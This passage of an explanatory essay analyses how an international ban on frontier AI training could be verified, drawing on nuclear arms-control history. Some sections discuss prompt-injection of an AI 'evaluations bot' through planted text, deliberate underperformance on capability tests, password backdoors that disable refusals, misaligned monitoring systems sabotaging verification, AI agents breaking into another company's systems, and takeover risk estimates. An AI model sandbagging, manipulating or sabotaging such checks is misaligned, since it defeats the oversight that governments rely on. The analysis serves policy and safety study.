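*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that research and policy work now can improve the prospects for later agreements by reducing their cost and the security concerns they raise. The crude ban is technically possible today, but it would never come into force if no major government were willing to give up its AI services or let a rival read its code. Whether there was a ban at all would then depend on the research, so a pessimist about technical work can take only limited comfort from the crude ban.

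### Projects that inspectors don't know about

Physical access can't replace technology at a site nobody has found. The methods for detecting small data centres are weak, so the best evidence of a secret project may come from someone who works on it. If a project has N staff and each has an independent probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 500 staff had a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of exposure would be 99%. With 20 staff, it would fall to 18%. A state would also choose loyal people and tell most of them very little. If that cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, a project with 500 staff would have a 39% chance of exposure.

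AI could make informants less useful. Scher points out that secret research currently needs both experts and chips, but would need only chips once AI systems could do the research themselves. Few people could expose a project that didn't need to recruit human researchers, and such a project might also advance faster. He concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for verifying limits on research.

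A suspicion is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this right. It may still deter violations, though nobody knows how a powerful state would react if another country invoked it. Scher proposes a similar power to search for secret AI research, perhaps with approval from an international judge.

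Hidden sites are therefore the main exception to the claim that research mostly makes restrictions more selective. A better way to find them would make any strict ban more effective, including a crude one.

### Research that leaves little trace

MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a data centre. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP.

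The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and its reporting threshold is 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of that threshold, in less than four days. Even perfect enforcement of the rules on chips would therefore miss much of the research that makes chips more productive.

Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them. Scher notes that many ideas work well in small tests but poorly at scale, and that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the size of the training run. He suggests reviewing the code for training on monitored clusters and rejecting unfamiliar methods that could advance frontier AI. A secret group could still invent such a method on a few chips but couldn't use it openly on a large cluster. Code review helps only if inspectors can confirm that the code they reviewed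 is the code that ran, which requires workload checks or very close supervision.

Inspectors could also watch the researchers. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number who matter, though the estimates he cites range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who counts. His proposals for declared organisations include several that need no new technology:

- resident auditors, like the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978
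- registration of research plans in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse
- regular statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way

Scher thinks the statements would be cheap but useless against a highly competent violator. He expects automated reviews to work best at declared organisations, with an AI system reading all the code and reporting only possible violations to inspectors. That would protect trade secrets, but the system would have to resist manipulation and refrain from sabotaging the review. Governments that couldn't trust such a system could use human auditors instead. This would require no progress in alignment, but the auditors would see far more of the organisation's work.

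The law might slow AI research more than any monitoring would. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and a loss of investment would cut work on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. At the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same fall would take 42 years with a tenth of the effort.

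That calculation is probably too favourable. The first researchers to leave might be the least productive, a government could protect its own secret team, and AI systems could replace some of the people who left. Still, a ban on research could slow progress a great deal without catching everyone.

Governments would also have to watch scientists, and Scher warns that they could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, while monitoring software on researchers' computers could carry a lot.

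### Evidence from nuclear arms control

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, shows how much rivals can achieve by exchanging inspectors. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of a history on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets to Magna in Utah. FAS reports that American inspectors also carried out at least 452 other inspections and watched the destruction of the whole class of missiles.

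Copying this arrangement for AI would take many people. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which later ran the American operation at Votkinsk, used up to 30 people to monitor one site around the clock. Putting a team of 30 at every data centre that draws more than 10 MW would take 10,000 to 40,000 people, based on Pilz and Heim's estimate of how many such sites there are. Many of these sites have few AI chips, so the number needed could be much lower, especially if governments moved the chips into fewer buildings.

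Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States later concluded that Russia had developed and deployed a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, and Russia denied it. This suggests that a permanent ban needs permanent inspection, though it doesn't show that the inspectors had failed.

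The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objects that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons, and that arms control's method of counting and capping was never designed for such a capability. The objection is strongest against a selective ban, because inspectors have to separate forbidden uses of a chip from valuable ones. It is weaker against a crude ban, since inspectors can count chips much as they counted missiles.

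Talks on a nuclear test ban give more support to the case for research. In 1958, experts from East and West agreed that a workable system could detect secret tests, although they had seismic measurements from only one underground explosion. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes what happened when new American tests provided more data. The two sides fitted different formulas to the relationship between an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude M:

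- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton test, the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this difference greatly changes how many earthquakes a monitoring system would have to distinguish from such a test. The American team estimated 25,000 similar or larger earthquakes a year, while the Soviet team's final figure was 3,000, and each estimate supported the position of the team's own government.

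American scientists had also worked out that a large underground cavity might weaken the seismic signal from a nuclear test by a factor of up to 300, which made monitoring look harder. If they were right, a test 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb could escape detection.

The United States therefore insisted on visiting the sites of suspicious tremors. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time that the United States had reduced its demand to ten inspections a year and then to seven, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. A Soviet minister claimed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already agreed to three, according to Dean's letter in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963).

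Inspection procedure was an obstacle as well as the number of inspections. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American negotiator William Foster warns that a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block an inspection. The treaty signed later in 1963 banned only what governments could verify without entering each other's territory. It left out underground tests, which continued.

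Barth's account attributes the delay of a full ban more to politics than to engineers trying to perfect the monitoring system, which is the cause given in another version of this history. President Eisenhower had insisted that scientists agree on a monitoring system before political talks began, so any technical doubt could hold up a treaty. The scientists then divided along national lines. Some of the doubts were real, though. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported arms control, defended the theory about underground cavities even though it helped opponents of a ban.

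Van der Vink and Paine found a clearer case of misuse in the American–Soviet talks of 1982 to 1990, when opponents of a test ban misrepresented uncertainty in the monitoring as a fatal flaw. The talks also produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance. Better methods helped, but no method could fully answer opponents who demanded certainty.

### Better monitoring and the demand for more

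In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this history to AI and is less hopeful about what better instruments can do. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare and monitor any training run above a compute threshold. The information that proves compliance could also reveal military or commercial secrets. For example, routine reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power.

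Daley argues that these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. Better AI can make this worse, because the software that finds violations can also extract secrets from the same data, including data that inspectors collected years earlier.

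He draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because of this conflict between transparency and security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem depends on the technology. A missile silo is easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre is easy to see, like a silo, but it has many possible uses, like a fermenter.

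Daley's argument seriously qualifies the claim that research makes less intrusive checks possible. An instrument may keep inspectors out of the building and still reveal more than they would have seen on a visit. But he relies on historical comparisons and reasoning, and does not measure how strong the effect would be for AI. Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe is slight evidence against the effect, since it could still detect training when it took far fewer measurements. A crude ban would largely avoid the problem, because inspectors who find a chip switched off can learn little else from it.

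Daley's remedy also requires technical work. He wants instruments that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and he wants the inspected country to be able to check what the instruments collected and kept. Researchers would have to measure what each instrument leaks, including when someone combines its data with other sources. Daley cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he acknowledges that this work doesn't show the method would hold up against a state.

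Even with good instruments, governments must decide how much doubt is acceptable. The figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about risk by each government, not seismologists' calculations. Daley therefore recommends that rival countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but its work took two decades. For AI, he proposes short, repeated rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises.

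## Whether the division between technical and policy work survives

A ban on training large models depends on technical work, because it needs people who can count chips, estimate compute and check what data centres are running. It doesn't necessarily follow that someone who has lost hope in alignment should fund more of this work. Enforcement might itself depend on alignment, or the money might do more good if advocates spent it on persuading governments.

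### Two meanings of "technical work"

The futility argument uses "technical work" in two senses. Its supporters argue that alignment research is too hard to finish in time, but they conclude that technical work in general is futile. That includes jobs such as measuring a chip's power use, which could help a government enforce a limit on AI even if nobody ever solved alignment.

A defender can repair the argument by drawing the line elsewhere, between work that makes AI safe and work that makes rules enforceable. Engineers who secure chips would then be on the same side as lawyers and lobbyists, and the new version would run:

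1. Nobody will solve alignment before someone builds an AI system that needs it.
2. Work that makes AI safe reduces the danger only if it succeeds by then.
3. Effort should therefore go to rules and to the technical work that makes them enforceable.

This is close to what MIRI does. Its Technical Governance Team had six papers in a 2026 workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and Naci Cankaya's paper on exactly repeating inference won the best-paper award.

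The second step is still doubtful, because a ban could delay the deadline. Researchers who can't solve alignment in five years may be able to solve it in fifty. A temporary ban could end safely only if they had used the time well, so a successful ban would also make alignment research more valuable. A pessimist who dismisses the research entirely has to want a permanent ban or think that alignment is impossible, not just slow.

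The repaired argument implies that funders should move money from alignment research to enforcement research as well as to advocacy. A machine-learning researcher who has lost hope in alignment can still do technical work instead of becoming a lobbyist. According to *Technical governance*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, policy organisations have far more technical roles than qualified people to fill them. Most of the background that prepares someone for AI safety research is also useful in these roles, many of which need less technical depth. Employers in Washington often value even a bachelor's degree in computer science.

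The drawbacks are lower pay than in industry, less job security and, in some roles, more time spent writing and talking than building. The 80,000 Hours guide gives no count of vacancies, so it is better evidence that technical people can find such work than of how many the field needs. Several experts 80,000 Hours consulted thought one of the most useful skills was explaining technical matters to policymakers. A job spent doing that is both technical and policy work.

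### How far enforcement depends on alignment

An inspector can count chips, time their replies or measure their power use without knowing anything about a model's aims. Other parts of enforcement depend on alignment, some heavily.

| Mechanism | What it needs from alignment |
|---|---|
| Counting compute, registering chips, inspecting sites | nothing |
| Timed location checks and licences that run out | nothing |
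| Workload checks | nothing, unless AI systems write or run the checks |
| Tests that show a model has a dangerous ability | nothing |
| Tests that show a model lacks one | a way to detect deliberate underperformance |
| Verification by AI systems | AI that rival states can trust with narrow tasks |
| Models that refuse to help break a treaty | control over a model's behaviour, even against its owner's wishes |
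| Licences based on a full safety argument | anything from nothing to a solution, depending on the argument |

A strict ban relies mainly on the mechanisms at the top of the table. Those at the bottom would let governments permit more AI development, or check each other while revealing less. A regime that permits more development depends more on alignment research.

Scher and Thiergart describe a form of AI verification in which two rival states would jointly build an "evaluations bot". It would have direct access to a model's weights, run experiments on the model, retrain it where necessary and report only the result. A human evaluator with the same access could leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such systems need one to four years of development. The systems would have to be competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate, since a country under inspection might plant text in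 its files to make the bot falsely report compliance.

That requires some alignment, but much less than a safe superintelligence would. The bot would do a narrow job, and its makers could test it on cases where they knew the answer. But the hardest checks need the most capable systems, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a model capable enough for some task may not be trustworthy enough to do it.

Scher and Thiergart also consider training AI systems to refuse work that would aid violations, such as research into how to hide a large training run. They estimate this would take "1–100? years". Users can still get current models to break their rules, though Scher and Thiergart think a few years of substantial effort could fix this for models like today's. For much more capable models, they expect the problem to be about as hard as alignment in general.

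Treaty terms are also awkward to train into a model because some of them, such as compute limits, have to change, unlike a rule against making biological weapons. The model would have to accept genuine amendments and reject forged ones. The model's owner may also want to cheat. A government could train in a password that switches the refusals off, or retrain the model later. Researchers working on models that resist retraining mostly assume an attacker with less than 1% of the compute used to train the original, but a state might use more than 100% if it could hide the work. Scher and Thiergart still think refusals are worth pursuing because they would take few resources. That seems reasonable for an extra layer of protection, but a pessimist about alignment shouldn't design a treaty that depends on them.

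Licences could depend on alignment a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose a government permits a model only if its developer makes a convincing case that it won't cause a catastrophe. Scher and Thiergart take four possible arguments from earlier work:

- The model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.
- Safeguards around the model would stop it.
- The model could cause a catastrophe but is trustworthy.
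- Trustworthy AI advisers vouch for the model.

Only the arguments from trustworthiness require much progress in alignment. Without that progress, developers could get licences only for weak or closely contained models, and many pessimists would be content with that.

### Misaligned systems that attack the monitoring

Even the simplest mechanisms are based on the assumption that opponents have roughly today's technology. In an appendix on highly capable AI, Scher and Thiergart consider what happens when that assumption fails. They cite a security standard in which the most dangerous attackers are equivalent to about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Few states can mount such an operation now, but many more could with AI systems as good as human experts, and a state's most important operations might use 100,000 AI workers.

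Superintelligent AI systems might break the cryptography behind a chip's signed replies, or find a way to make advanced chips outside the monitored factories. AI could also strengthen the defence, but engineers can't quickly replace millions of chips whose security has failed. A misaligned system that governments had trusted to protect the monitoring might also sabotage it. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to try now to design mechanisms that would withstand superintelligent opponents.

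This weakens a ban less than it seems to, because a ban is supposed to stop anyone from building such systems. The monitoring has to work against people and weaker AI. Weaker AI can still do harm, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

The ban does have to come first. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest public models fit into about one terabyte. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and no developer can yet prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

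Basic enforcement can therefore work without alignment, but only if it starts before AI systems can defeat it. Scher and Thiergart worry that governments may not agree to ambitious restrictions until after that point.

### Whether tools or political will are scarcer

A ban needs both monitoring tools and governments that want one. If there are plenty of tools but little political will, the next million dollars should go to advocacy.

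Some advocates who spend their time with policymakers already complain that experts keep refining proposals that nobody in power has asked for. Green-Lowe, of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. Some advocates would prefer one advocate per researcher, or even three.

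Their best evidence is that governments and companies don't use the measures they already have. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for the ingredients of dangerous viruses. Experts have recommended this for years, it costs relatively little, and the American government's AI plan mentions it, but in mid-2026 it was still not compulsory. SaferAI, which rates how well AI developers manage risk, gave its top company 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already used by at least one developer would score 59%, without any new research.

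Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has estimated how political will affects the risk of AI systems taking over. He put the risk at 45% in a world like today's, where perhaps ten people at each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and at 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. By July 2026 he had raised the second estimate to about 19%, so the agreement would reduce the risk by 58% instead of 84%.

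Greenblatt's estimates are one person's judgements, and they measure more than political will. His safer world has an enforceable agreement, and part of the benefit comes from giving researchers time to finish and apply their safety work. The estimates suggest that political will is very valuable, but not that it can replace technical work. They are also hard to reconcile with the futility argument, because extra time is of little use to research that can't succeed. The ratio of researchers to advocates covers AI governance as a whole, so it doesn't show how many people work on chip security or workload checks.

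People who build measurement tools for AI reply that technology can create political will, or reduce how much of it a policy needs. Infrared imaging let satellites trace methane leaks, and the European Union then required imported fossil fuels to meet standards that satellites could verify. Fuel-economy rules became practical once regulators had a machine that tested every car in the same way. Cheap solar power made the cleaner choice profitable, so its spread depended less on politics.

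Solar power is a poor comparison for a ban on training, because a solar panel gives its buyer cheap electricity while a chip monitor offers an AI company little that it wants. Cutting methane emissions is a closer comparison, but European governments already wanted to do that before satellites helped them. DNA screening shows that a cheap, workable measure can go unused for years.

Export controls have the opposite problem, with plenty of political will but not enough technical knowledge. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the loophole that let companies use restricted chips remotely, according to 80,000 Hours. The earlier rules had failed because officials measured the wrong properties of a chip. Whether will or technical knowledge is scarcer depends on the policy, and for a ban it is clearly will.

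### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let W be the chance that governments come to want a ban in time, and F the chance that they could enforce it if they did. The chance of success S is then:

S = W × F

Suppose that W is 5% and F is 30%. Neither figure is an estimate, and the table shows only how the two interact.

| Change | Will | Feasibility | Success | Gain |
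|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | |
| Ten points more feasibility | 5% | 40% | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
| Ten points more will | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 3.0 points |
| Ten points more feasibility, which adds 2 points of will | 7% | 40% | 2.8% | 1.3 points |
| Ten points more feasibility, which adds 6.25 points of will | 11.25% | 40% | 4.5% | 3.0 points |

If the two factors don't affect each other, raising will by a point is worth six times as much as raising feasibility by a point, because will is six times scarcer. Funding research would still be the better choice if raising feasibility by a point cost less than a sixth as much as raising will by a point, but nobody has measured either cost.

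The last two rows cover the case where better tools make governments more willing. A government that doubts it could catch a cheating rival has a good reason not to sign. Scher and Thiergart expect effective verification to help bring agreements about, as it has before. Barnett lists a failure of chip monitoring among the things that could directly cause states to refuse verification. But on these numbers, research would do as much good as advocacy only if a ten-point gain in feasibility more than doubled the will for a ban.

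Political will can also make a ban more feasible. A government that wanted one could pay for the research, give engineers access to its data centres and order manufacturers to cooperate. The model also leaves out the choice between kinds of ban. Research helps more with a selective ban than with a crude one, which governments could already enforce.

### Work that has to start early

Advocates could get policy changed within weeks of a disaster, but nobody can design and install secure hardware that fast. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a sealed enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time until enough are in use. Chips that can run models but not train them would need at least two years before mass production, if engineers can make them at all.

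A data centre that rival states trust to re-run each other's work could also take years to build, because each side would have to rule out flaws that a manufacturer had hidden in the chips. If public alarm after a disaster lasted 12 months, negotiators would have only in-person inspections and the tools that engineers had started building well before the disaster.

More efficient algorithms would keep shrinking the project that inspectors have to find. In the fastest estimate Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixtyfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 28 in two years.

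Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classifies them by how easily anyone could undo them.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | existing chips that nobody can track; new chips that nobody can track | monitoring that operators can defeat |
| Training limits | more efficient algorithms; new training methods and heavier use of inference | distributed training; failed restrictions on research | |
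| Dangerous models | development; release; release of models that can run and copy themselves | | |
| Politics | | dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | influence of AI companies; refusal of verification; weak enforcement |

The five changes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all concern algorithms or models. He is more hopeful about politics, where he rates two obstacles as difficult to reverse and three as reversible. But better monitoring wouldn't prevent any of those five changes by itself. Only restrictions on training or research would, and they need political will, so his ratings don't favour doing technical work now and leaving persuasion for later. Monitoring research deals most directly with operators who defeat the monitoring, a problem he thinks governments could fix later. His analysis therefore supports early restrictions and chip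 tracking more strongly than research, except for research that takes years to finish.

Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip-making equipment in few countries, funding monitoring research and requiring developers to report what their models can do. These measures need much less political will than a ban, because a government could adopt all of them without deciding to stop anything. He thinks they would cost relatively little, and he recommends acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. This is a good answer to advocates who say that research can wait for political will, because governments would only have to keep a ban possible.

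### What governments have asked for so far

Recent talks between the United States and China show some demand for technical work, though not for a ban. In September 2026, Roytburg reported that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue while President Trump publicly rejected guardrails (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and President Xi then agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

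Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries had also agreed to alert each other to serious incidents, but VOA (2026) reported days before the summit that the alert system was not yet working.

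After the summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would cover or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement.

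Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be hard because an inspector might be able to confirm that a weapons system has a step for human approval, but not that a later update had kept it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and no inspection of the software would reveal that.

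None of these agreements limits training. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, doubted that people could keep control of a vastly superior system. By one count in mid-2026, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

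That falls far short of the political will for a ban, but two of the measures already need technical work. Exchanging testing methods requires tests whose results mean the same thing to both countries. An alert system needs a definition of a serious incident and a way to confirm reports without exposing military secrets. Researchers could work on these now for governments that have asked for the results.

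### Surveillance and concentrated power

Governments could use enforcement tools without ever agreeing to a ban, or keep them after a ban ended. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring home computers could violate privacy rights and that tracking researchers raises similar concerns. They think the risk from dangerous AI would probably outweigh these concerns in most cases. Someone who puts that risk at 1% instead of 45% has much less reason to agree.

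Some measures that make tracking easier would also concentrate power. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and giving them remote access to large data centres instead. A university that owned no chips would depend on a few big companies, which could raise their prices or cut it off. Some of those companies also develop frontier AI, and Barnett lists the growing influence of AI companies as a threat to restraint.

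One group of countries can also use control over chips against another. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which includes joint action against smuggling. VOA reported that a Chinese government spokesperson, asked about the declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. A chip registry that grew out of this cooperation could later help verify a treaty, but China would have good reason to distrust it.

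Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military sites and other computing, which can reduce some of these dangers because inspectors see less of what doesn't concern them. Acting early also helps, because inspectors can concentrate on industrial sites while dangerous training still takes thousands of chips. If governments wait until a few chips are enough, they will have to monitor small businesses and homes or give up on enforcement.

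The danger of misuse is therefore a reason to start by counting chips at large sites and to be much more cautious about tools that watch people. It is also a reason for people who fear surveillance to join the research, because engineers determine much of what a device can reveal before any government decides how to use it.
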